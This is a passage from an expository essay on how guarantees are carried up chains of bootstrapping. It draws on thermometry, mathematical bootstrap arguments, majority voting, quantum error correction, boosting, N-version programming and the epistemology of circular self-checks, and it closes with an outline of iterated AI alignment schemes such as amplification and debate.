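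Chang's answer is *epistemic iteration*. People adopt an imperfect standard without proof, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The original standard for temperature was the sense of touch. People accepted early instruments that showed only whether something was warmer or cooler because they mostly agreed with touch, and could then use them to correct it. For example, if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives one reading.

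With these instruments, researchers could look for events that always happen at about the same temperature, such as water freezing or boiling, and use them to mark a numerical scale. They still had to choose a fluid. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when filled with air at different densities, so Regnault preferred air.

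Instruments can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. All the air thermometers could have been wrong in the same way, just as BIPM's working standards all lost mass together. A different starting point might also have led to a different, equally consistent scale. Chang largely accepts these objections. In mathematics, repeated approximation can approach an answer that is fixed in advance, but Chang does not claim that epistemic iteration must do so. He judges progress by whether later standards are more precise and consistent, and cover a wider range.

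Physicists later found a partial answer. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule in the 1850s let physicists estimate how far an air thermometer departs from that definition, and the corrections were small. The experiments used ordinary thermometers, so they depended on the kind of scale they were correcting. This mattered little because a small error in a small correction hardly changes the result. But the estimate also depended on the theory, and agreement among thermometers could not have shown that the theory was right.

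## When does repeating a step make a guarantee stronger?

Some constructions shrink errors at every step, as Thomson and Joule's corrections to the air thermometer did, so the guarantee gets stronger as the chain gets longer. They work only when the quality of the starting material is above a threshold, which is often sharp.

### A bound that improves itself

Mathematicians who study waves often need to show that a solution to an equation never grows too large. One of their standard tools is the *bootstrap argument*, which Terence Tao states in general form in the textbook *Nonlinear Dispersive Equations* (2006). It uses a weaker statement about each moment in time, the hypothesis, and a stronger one, the conclusion. The mathematician has to show four things:

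1. The hypothesis holds at some moment.
2. Whenever the hypothesis holds at a moment, the conclusion holds at that moment too.
3. If the conclusion holds at a moment, the hypothesis holds at all moments close enough to it.
4. If the conclusion holds at a series of moments that close in on a final one, it also holds at the final one.

The conclusion then holds at every moment, because condition 3 extends the hypothesis a little further in time, condition 2 implies the conclusion there, and condition 4 keeps this process from stopping partway.

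Suppose a quantity *f* changes continuously, starts at 1, and always satisfies *f* ≤ 1 + 0.1*f*². The inequality alone doesn't limit *f*, since even *f* = 100 satisfies it. But if *f* is at most 2, then *f*² is at most 4, so *f* is at most 1.4, which is a stronger bound than the one we assumed. To exceed 2, *f* would have to pass through 1.7, because it changes continuously. The inequality fails at 1.7, where the right-hand side is only about 1.29. So *f* never exceeds 2, and the bound of 1.4 always holds.

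Using 1.4 as the new assumption gives a bound of 1.196, and repeating the step gives 1.143, then 1.131. These bounds approach 1.127, the smaller solution of *f* = 1 + 0.1*f*². The larger solution is 8.873, and the inequality rules out every value between the two. A quantity that starts at 1 therefore stays below this gap, while one that starts at 10 is already above it and could grow forever.

With 0.3 in place of 0.1, assuming *f* ≤ 2 gives only *f* ≤ 2.2, which is weaker than the assumption. No other starting assumption helps, because *f* = 1 + 0.3*f*² has no solution and so there is no gap in the values *f* can take. The argument works when the coefficient is below 0.25 and fails completely otherwise.

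Continuity matters just as much, because a discontinuous *f* could jump from 1 to 9 without ever violating the inequality. The argument still works if each jump is smaller than the gap, which is about 7.7 wide.

In research, getting the better bound is usually the hard part. *Bootstrap*, a chapter of a mathematical monograph, improves two of the several bounds its main theorem needs, and most of the work is estimating one side of the equation.

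### Voting among unreliable parts

In January 1952, John von Neumann lectured on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. The lectures appeared in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

The basic method is a vote. Three copies of a part do the same job, and the machine uses the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, all three are wrong with probability *p*³ and exactly two are wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

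A second round of voting takes the majority of the results from three groups of three copies, so it requires nine copies. Voting again among the same three copies would repeat the first result.

| Error of one copy | After one round (3 copies) | After two rounds (9 copies) | After three rounds (27 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0023 | 0.000016 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
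| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 |

Taking a majority vote among three copies of a machine that err independently makes the result more reliable if each copy's error rate is below one half, but less reliable if it is above. Well below one half, repeating the vote reduces errors very quickly, because each round roughly squares the error rate while only tripling the number of copies. Reliability amplification, a proposal for AI systems, relies on the same kind of vote.

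These figures assume that the device counting the votes never fails. If it gives the wrong output with probability *e*, the error after a round is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). With *e* = 0.01, an initial error of 0.1 falls to 0.037, then 0.014, and settles near 0.0103. More rounds can't lower it further, because the result can never be more reliable than the last such device. If *e* is one-sixth or more, the error drifts toward one half, no better than a coin toss, even when the original parts are perfect.

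Von Neumann avoided relying on a single last voter by sending each signal on a bundle of wires and letting the state of most of the wires determine its value. At each stage, many voters work side by side, each combining three wires chosen at random and producing one wire of the next bundle. If the voters fail 1 percent of the time, about 1 percent of the wires are wrong at any moment. In a bundle of 100 wires that err independently at this rate, the chance that half or more are wrong is less than one in 10⁷⁰. Lecture slides by Leverentz and Thomas (2018), *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarize the result that enough redundancy can bring the probability of error as close to zero as the designer likes.

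Confidence in a report falls with each witness in Hooper's chain. But when a bundle of wires carries each signal and a vote is taken at every stage, the share of wrong wires stays at about 1 percent, however many stages there are. Gács (1986) points out that information decays even in storage, so a reliable machine has to keep correcting all of it at once.

In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann had hoped to explain how brains work reliably, but was apparently disappointed that he had to assume better neurons than real brains were likely to have.

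### Quantum computers below the threshold

The best current tests of such a threshold come from quantum computers, whose parts are much less reliable than ordinary electronics. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* uses ordinary bits to explain the problem. If each 0 is stored as 000 and each 1 as 111, a majority vote can correct one error. Five copies allow it to correct two, but there are also more bits that can fail, so five copies are better than three only if each bit is reliable enough.

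A *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Physicists can't store three copies and take a vote, because an unknown combination can't be copied and measuring it destroys it. Instead, they spread one *logical* qubit over many *physical* qubits and repeatedly measure how these compare with one another. The comparisons show where something has gone wrong without revealing the stored value, and an ordinary computer program calculates the most likely errors.

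Like von Neumann's voters, the operations that find errors also cause some. The *threshold theorem*, which several groups proved in the 1990s, shows that this need not be fatal. If physical parts fail with a probability *p* below some threshold *p*ₜₕ, adding qubits improves the correction faster than it adds errors. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual approximate formula:

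*logical error rate ∝ (p / pₜₕ)^((d + 1)/2)*

Here *d* is the *distance* of the code, a measure of its redundancy. At distance 3, two errors in the wrong places can make the code fail. At distance 5 it takes three, and at distance 7, four. Increasing the distance by two therefore divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*, which researchers call the *suppression factor*. A factor above 1 means the machine's error rate is below the threshold.

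For years, the factor was close to 1. The survey *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025) lists an early experiment in which increasing the code distance from 3 to 5 reduced the error per cycle only from 3.028 to 2.914 percent. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reported the first clear success. Its distance-7 logical qubit used 101 physical qubits and lasted 2.4 times as long as the best of them.

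| Machine | Physical qubits | Distances compared | Suppression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, 2024 | Superconducting circuits | 3, 5 and 7 | 2.14 |
| Neutral-atom processor, 2025 | Single atoms | 3 and 5 | 2.14 |
| IBM Nighthawk, October 2026 | Superconducting circuits | 3 to 6 | 1.68 and 1.85 |
| Quantinuum Helios, October 2026 | Trapped ions | 3, 5 and 7 | 12 |

The neutral-atom figure, from *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), covers only four rounds of correction. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (Kan, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports the two IBM figures, one for each of two kinds of stored value. In each case, the experiment increased the protection against only one type of error.

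Helios is far ahead of the others. Its logical error rate per cycle fell from 550 in a million at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and about 5 at distance 7. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports the distance-7 rate as a record low. That figure is rough because it comes from three failures in 29,000 runs, and the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million. The suppression factor is probably between 10 and 15.

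Such a large factor saves many qubits. If the trends continued, Google's machine would need distance 27, and 1,457 physical qubits, to get below one error per million cycles. Helios would need only distance 9, or about 121 qubits if its layout grew in the same way. Being just below the threshold is enough in theory, but it requires many more qubits than being far below it.

### Errors that arrive together

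The formula assumes that errors are scattered. A code that can survive three errors at once is little help if one event causes thirty.

Google's team looked for such events using a simpler code that protects against only one type of error, which let them reach distance 29. At first the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 each time the distance increased by two. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the rate leveled off at about one error per 10 billion cycles. The worst failures came from six bursts in 5.5 hours of running. Each burst affected a neighborhood of about 30 qubits, and the cause was unknown.

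Earlier Google hardware had a burst of errors about every ten seconds, which kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million. Preskill (2025) reports in *Beyond NISQ* that redesigning the qubits reduced the frequency to about once an hour, and he expects other kinds of machine to have their own mysterious and damaging rare events. A larger code would not have removed the limit set by either the frequent bursts or the hourly ones. Engineers had to find the common cause of the frequent bursts and redesign the qubits, and they will probably have to do the same for the hourly ones.

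Correlations also weaken codes in less dramatic ways. In Google's processor, a qubit can "leak" into a state that is neither 0 nor 1 and then disturb neighboring qubits for several cycles. Removing leaked states reduced detected errors by only 12 percent but raised the suppression factor by 35 percent. On IBM's processor, Kan and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger code shrank in runs of up to 150 rounds, while correlations between distant rounds built up.

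Being below the threshold on average isn't enough either. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that a few poor qubits significantly limit error suppression on the same IBM processor, even though its average component should be below the threshold.

### Boosting a weak learner

A learning program studies examples with known answers, such as emails labeled as spam or not spam, and produces a rule for classifying new ones. A *weak learner* is a program whose rules are right only slightly more often than a coin toss. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that a weak learner can be made as accurate as anyone likes, using a technique now called *boosting*.

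Training three rules on the same sort of examples and taking a vote might achieve nothing, because all three could make the same mistakes. Schapire's method changes the examples each time:

1. Train the first rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train the second on a mixture in which the first rule is right exactly half the time.
3. Train the third only on examples where the first two rules disagree.
4. Use the majority verdict of the three.

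Suppose three rules classify 1,000 new emails by majority vote, and each rule is wrong on 40 percent of the kind of examples used to train it. The first rule gets 400 emails wrong. Suppose the second gets 40 percent of those wrong (160) and 40 percent of the other 600 wrong (240). The majority is wrong on the 160 emails that both rules get wrong. The two rules disagree on 480 emails, so the third rule decides these and gets 192 wrong. The majority vote therefore makes 352 mistakes, compared with 400 for the first rule alone.

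This is what 3*p*² − 2*p*³ gives for *p* = 0.4, although the rules' mistakes are not independent. Suppose the second rule instead repeats 320 of the first rule's 400 mistakes and makes no new ones. It is still wrong on 40 percent of its mixture, because the first rule's mistakes make up half of that mixture and the second rule gets 80 percent of them wrong. Both rules are wrong on 320 emails, they disagree about 80, and the third rule gets 32 of those 80 wrong, so the total is again 352.

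The second rule cannot copy the first, because a copy would be right exactly half the time on the second mixture, and a weak learner must do better than that. Repeating the whole procedure reduces the error from 0.352 to 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and then 0.028, using up to 243 rules.

This works only if the learner beats a coin toss on *every* distribution of examples, including the mixtures that the method creates. Suppose a program always classifies 200 easy emails out of 1,000 correctly and can only guess at the other 800. It gets about 600 right, the same score as the weak learner above. But its first two rules never disagree about an easy email, so the third rule trains only on hard ones and learns nothing. If the guesses are independent, the vote still gets 400 emails wrong, 200 because the first two rules are both wrong and 200 because they disagree and the third guesses wrong.

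A test on ordinary emails would not distinguish this program from a true weak learner. The assumption that a learner does better than chance everywhere is therefore much stronger than it sounds, and it replaces the independence von Neumann needed. The method also requires correct labels, since it uses them to find each rule's mistakes. If people have mislabeled some emails, later rules will concentrate on those.

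### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Running three copies of a program and taking a vote doesn't protect against programming mistakes, because every copy has the same bugs. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run together, and the system uses the majority output. The benefit depends on how often the programs fail on the same input.

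John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of this, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

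Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that they had strong reasons to trust. A program failed if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

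The students had not copied one another. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have coincided even once.

Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Other shared failures came from bugs that looked unrelated. The later paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that different bugs can still cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

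Even when programmers work separately, their programs' failures won't be independent if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in a thousand inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they fail together once in 10,000.

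### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. According to the reply, Avizienis dismissed the work as a measure of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Others complained that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, or that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in which identical faults were rare.

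Knight and Leveson had good answers to most of these criticisms. Their programs failed on average 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in one of the UCLA experiments, though that one may have used harder inputs. The students had also done their own testing in addition to the acceptance tests. The six-program experiment had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification limited diversity by prescribing many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that one of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It reached the same conclusion about independence as they did.

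The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines each work differently from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson agreed that their result might not extend to other programs, and said they had never claimed N-version programming was useless.

In one experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three using a majority vote failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 1. Voting was worth having, but assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. An error of that size would matter a great deal in aviation, where regulators want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours.

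### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and combining 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

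Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent did not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Both programs failed at least once in 146 of the cross-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Another study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found that voting among three programs achieved only 43 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

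Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. That seems right, but the average overstates the benefit, because one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures and almost any vote would have overruled it. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two programs that had never failed individually, so their votes could not have gone wrong.

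Using different people, languages or models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. For example, Lean's official kernel and nanoda could accept the same false proof. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. Hardware designers still miss some of these causes, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

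Another option is to use redundancy only to detect errors. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs. Two programs that disagree have no majority, so if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to land. Swedish railways turned their signals red when two programs disagreed. This method still misses any error that both programs make, but it doesn't depend on the majority being right, and it works wherever there is a safe way to stop.

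## What separates a sound chain from a circular one?

Checking a source of information only against itself shows nothing, because agreement is certain. This is worse than comparing two programs that share an error, where agreement still shows a little. Philosophers have struggled to say which rule of good reasoning such a self-check breaks, because every step can look acceptable.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

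In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it indicates, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about whether it works. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons when she looks at it:

1. On this occasion, the gauge reads F.
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the tank.

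She does this on many days, with different readings, and records a match every time. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never looks in the tank. She gets line 2 from the gauge, so line 3 compares the reading with itself. If the needle had been stuck at F while the tank was empty, she would have recorded the same perfect score.

Vogel aimed the example at *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her belief in line 1 is justified. The gauge is in fact reliable, so her belief in line 2 is justified too. Line 3 follows by deduction, and generalizing from many cases is normally reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing the gauge is reliable, although nothing she did could have revealed whether it works.

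Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, contrasts her procedure with an independent check, such as measuring the fuel with a dipstick. The difference is easy to calculate. When something passes a test, the odds that it is sound change as follows:

*new odds = old odds × (chance that a sound one passes) / (chance that a flawed one passes)*

Suppose the gauge has four marks, a working gauge always agrees with an accurate dipstick, and a broken one agrees a quarter of the time by luck. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge works by four. If the odds start even, five agreements raise them to 1,024 to 1. Roxanne's own test leaves the odds even no matter how often she repeats it, because a broken gauge would pass every time, just as a working one would.

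### Easy knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Theories that reject this principle let people collect facts from an unchecked source and then use those facts to certify it. Stewart Cohen called the result *easy knowledge* and argued in 2002 that reliabilism is only one of many theories with this problem. In a later paper, he adds that the problem takes essentially the same form for theories that base justification on evidence instead of reliability.

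An even quicker route uses only deduction. Roxanne sees the needle at F and believes that the tank is full. A full tank is not empty, so she can deduce that the needle is not stuck at F while the tank is empty, even though she never checked for that fault.

Accepting the principle creates a serious problem, at least if the knowledge of reliability has to come first. To learn that the gauge is reliable, Roxanne needs another source, such as the dipstick. But she must first know that the dipstick is reliable, which requires a third source, and so on. Her sources are finite, so she eventually has to reuse one. Ancient skeptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. The philosopher James Van Cleve concludes that we must either allow some easy knowledge or accept that we know almost nothing.

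Some philosophers reply that a person whose beliefs fit together well enough can gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability at the same time. Roxanne's beliefs about the gauge already fit together perfectly, and Van Cleve objects that she could get the knowledge just as easily as before, by the same steps.

Crispin Wright's solution is to require prior support for trusting a source, but not to require that this support always be evidence. He holds that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence, because otherwise they could not investigate anything. A fuel gauge is not one of these sources, so Roxanne still needs evidence that hers is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wright gives a practical reason for trusting perception, which does not make perception more likely to be reliable. Engineers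 are usually better off, because they can choose a seed that they have some evidence for, such as a program short enough to read.

### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum's diagnosis starts from the old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. He calls an investigation *no-lose* if it meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the investigator has no adequate justification for the claim.
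2. She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for rejecting it.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

He illustrates this with a king who hears an unreliable rumor that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell stories of his conquests. If the rumor is true, the stories must be true, and if it is false, Giacomo must invent convincing ones. The rumor is in fact true, and so is every story. If the king were entitled to believe the stories, he could deduce that the rumor was true. But the king ordered the stories himself, and he would have heard much the same thing whether or not the rumor was true.

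Roxanne's procedure is also no-lose if she knows in advance how she will reason and accepts a theory that permits it. She knows she will record only matches, so nothing she does can count against the gauge.

Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because someone who asks "Am I conscious?" can only get the answer yes, and that answer is still good. Titelbaum replies that such a person already had justification for the answer before asking, so the first condition isn't met. He also allows some one-sided searches. A mathematician who tests the whole numbers one by one for some property may find an example but can never establish this way that none exists. This isn't a no-lose investigation, because the mathematician doesn't know of any date by which an existing example would have turned up.

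The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to make missing support visible. Titelbaum proves that, under some standard assumptions, no-lose investigations are impossible for people who can always tell when they lack justification. Suppose such a person finished without justification for the claim. She would notice this, and she knows she would have gained justification if the claim were true, so she could deduce that it is false. The second condition rules that out, so she is certain to finish with justification. But if she already knows that she will have justification for the claim, she has justification for it now, which contradicts the first condition.

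A test that can fail may still provide little evidence. Suppose the dashboard has a warning light that detects one in ten gauge faults. Roxanne's investigation is no longer no-lose, because the light could come on. But if it stays off, the odds that the gauge works improve only by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and her recorded matches still add nothing. She needs a test that would *probably* fail if the gauge were broken.

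Whether a check exposes a fault also depends on the kind of fault. GCC's comparison of successive builds catches many accidental mistakes, but a back door like Thompson's passes every time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would notice random errors because they would form masses of inconsistent beliefs, but would go on trusting vision that was systematically wrong. The agreement among Regnault's air thermometers was likewise good evidence against random faults but poor evidence against a fault they all shared.

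### The no-feedback rule

Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010 that Roxanne's reasoning becomes unreliable through her intermediate conclusions, even if every step is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains his idea of *feedback*. A person infers intermediate conclusions from some premises, then infers a final conclusion from those intermediate conclusions. Feedback occurs when the final conclusion is more probable given the intermediate conclusions than given the premises. Weisberg's rule forbids relying on the extra probability.

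In the example with four marks, five real matches would make it 99.9 percent probable that the gauge works. But Roxanne inferred her matches from five readings, and those readings alone leave the probability at 50 percent, assuming a broken gauge would produce similar readings. The other 49.9 points came from treating her inferences as new observations. The rule doesn't affect the dipstick argument, because the dipstick measurements are among its premises and already make the conclusion probable.

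This diagnosis seems to identify the mistake more precisely than Titelbaum's, since it would also apply if the dashboard had a warning light, but its scope is less clear. Titelbaum describes a version in which Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so one recorded match is enough for her to deduce that it is always right. According to Briesen, Weisberg's rule constrains inductive reasoning, and this version contains no induction. The probability that the gauge is always right still jumps from 50 to 100 percent without any new evidence, so a rule that covered only induction would be too narrow.

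Briesen uses Weisberg's idea to defend reliabilism. Bootstrapping would certify bad gauges as readily as good ones, so it is an unreliable process, and reliabilists can reject it by their own standard. Vogel had objected that one can describe any piece of reasoning broadly or narrowly, and that it may count as reliable under one description but not the other. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty with every belief and have to solve it anyway. That reply is fair, but reliabilists still have no agreed solution.

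### Accepting some circularity

William Alston accepted that circular arguments can sometimes justify their conclusions. People cannot establish that perception is reliable without using perception at some point, but Alston held that if it is reliable, a record of its successes can still justify believing that it is. He admitted that the same holds for gazing into a crystal ball, so such an argument doesn't help anyone distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

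Others have suggested that circular arguments fail only as persuasion. Someone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the premises, so the argument cannot change that person's mind. Michael Bergmann adds that circular arguments cannot restore confidence once a person has a reason to doubt the source they rely on. For example, if programmers suspect their compiler after a break-in, rebuilding it with the suspect binary would not show that it is safe.

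Neither explanation fits Roxanne very well. She isn't trying to persuade anybody and has no particular doubts about the gauge. She doesn't know whether it works, and recording matches doesn't seem to be a way to find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem has no completely satisfactory solution.

Engineers may have to rely on perception in general, but they rarely need to prove that it is reliable. They do need to tell a good gauge from a bad one, and Alston's account gives them no more reason than Titelbaum's to use Roxanne's method for this.

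### Using one part of a theory to test another

Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that Weisberg's blanket ban goes too far, and that fairly modest restrictions from an older discussion in the philosophy of science are enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

In that field, "bootstrapping" already had a more respectable meaning. Clark Glymour proposed in 1980 that scientists can use one part of a theory to help test another. Żytkow (1986) quotes the definition as a three-part relation in which evidence confirms a hypothesis *with respect to* a theory.

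Suppose an experimenter wants to test the law that a spring's stretch equals a constant *k* times the weight hanging from it. A 2-kilogram weight stretches the spring by 6 centimetres, so if the law is right, *k* is 3 centimetres per kilogram and a 5-kilogram weight should stretch the spring by 15 centimetres. The test isn't circular, even though the experimenter used the law to calculate *k*, because the second weight could stretch the spring by 17 centimetres instead, which would be evidence against the law.

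The second weight makes the experiment a test of the law. With only the first, the experimenter could calculate that *k* is 3 and then "predict" a stretch of 6 centimetres, but no measurement could have contradicted the law. Roxanne does the same thing when she works out the fuel level from a reading and compares it with that reading. Glymour's account excludes such cases by requiring that the data could have counted against the hypothesis. Thomson and Joule's work on the air thermometer met this requirement because their experiments could have revealed a large error.

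Requiring that a test be able to fail did not settle what counts as good evidence. Żytkow reports that David Christensen found cases that met Glymour's definition even though the evidence seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis. Glymour added a condition in 1983 to exclude these cases, but Christensen renewed the criticism in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*.

### Six conditions for a sound chain

The engineering and mathematical cases suggest six conditions that help a guarantee hold at each step up a chain. Some appear in published work, usually for one kind of chain. The rest are inferences from comparing the cases.

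| Condition | Case that meets it | Case that fails it | Case that succeeds without it | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seed has support from outside the chain | Guix's hex0, which a person can read in full | The leaked test key in PKfail | Three surface plates, none of them flat at first | Stated by Wright for sources of knowledge |
| A check would probably fail if the flaw were present | Diverse double-compiling | GCC's stage comparison, against a self-reproducing back door | Theories extended by reflection principles | Titelbaum states that a check must be able to fail; "probably" is inferred |
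| The guarantee includes fitness to perform the next step | Tao's bootstrap argument | Agent 0, which cannot approve a successor | Yogurt made from fresh shop culture every time | Stated by Tao for equations; inferred in general |
| The chain removes error at least as fast as error enters | Quantinuum's Helios | Language models trained repeatedly on their own output | A short calibration chain | Stated in the threshold theorem for quantum computers; inferred in general |
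| The checkers do not share the flaw | Kibble balances and silicon spheres | Lean's official kernel and Lean4Lean, on nested types | Boosting, in which rules may repeat each other's mistakes | Stated by Wheeler for compilers, and by Knight and Leveson for redundant programs |
| People can go back to the seed and repeat the chain | Go's compilers, which anyone can rebuild from Go 1.4 | A self-hosting compiler whose first ancestors are lost | A logical qubit, whose original state nobody can copy | Inferred; traceability requires a documented chain, which is part of it |

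When a chain succeeds without one of these conditions, something else usually compensates for its absence. The three plates can start out uneven because comparing them in pairs reveals their errors. Boosting tolerates repeated mistakes because correct labels from outside expose them. Users of a calibration chain know roughly how much accuracy it has lost, so they can stop before the loss matters.

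Extending a theory by reflection principles preserves soundness, so if the first theory is sound, the later ones need no checks. But if the first theory contains a false axiom, every later theory inherits it, and no step will reveal the mistake. A chain that relies on soundness-preserving steps instead of frequent checks therefore needs a more reliable starting point.

Fitness for the next step is easy to overlook because a result can be excellent in itself and still be a poor starting point for the next one, as with store-bought yogurt and Agent 0. Testing how good a result is does not show what it can produce.

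A chain that faithfully passes on its properties will pass on flaws as well as guarantees, as with Thompson's back door and the altered `strip` in NixOS. Reliable copying is therefore valuable only when there are separate grounds for trusting what the chain copies.

A chain can appear to meet these conditions and still fail. Lean's official kernel and nanoda had different bugs, yet both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. When someone is deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted, a sound chain also requires that no single input make both checkers fail.

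## How do iterated alignment schemes try to carry a guarantee upward?

People can tell whether an AI system has summarized a short article well, but not whether a million lines of code it wrote are safe to run. Several alignment schemes try to extend human judgment from the first kind of task to the second by having AI systems help with the parts people can't check alone.

| Scheme | Seed | Step | Check | Guarantee |
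|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person who answers easy questions well | A model learns to imitate the person working with copies of the model | The person can notice when the copies' answers conflict | The model answers as the person would with far more time and help |
| Recursive reward modeling | A person who can rate simple results | AI assistants help the person rate the next system's results | The person's ratings | The system pursues what the person wants |
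| Debate | A person who can settle small disputes | Two models narrow a large dispute to a smaller one | Each model can attack the other's claims | The honest answer wins |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weak supervisor that is usually right | A stronger model learns from the supervisor's answers | A comparison with correct answers, where they exist | The stronger model does the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes |

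### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. The person can then use copies of the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

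At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. Later the person mostly coordinates. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask copies of the model about cost, usefulness and risks, and the copies could split cost into construction and maintenance. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these judgments along with the skill.

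Their "key assumption" is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. The coordination can be very inefficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, the single copy still has something to learn from them.

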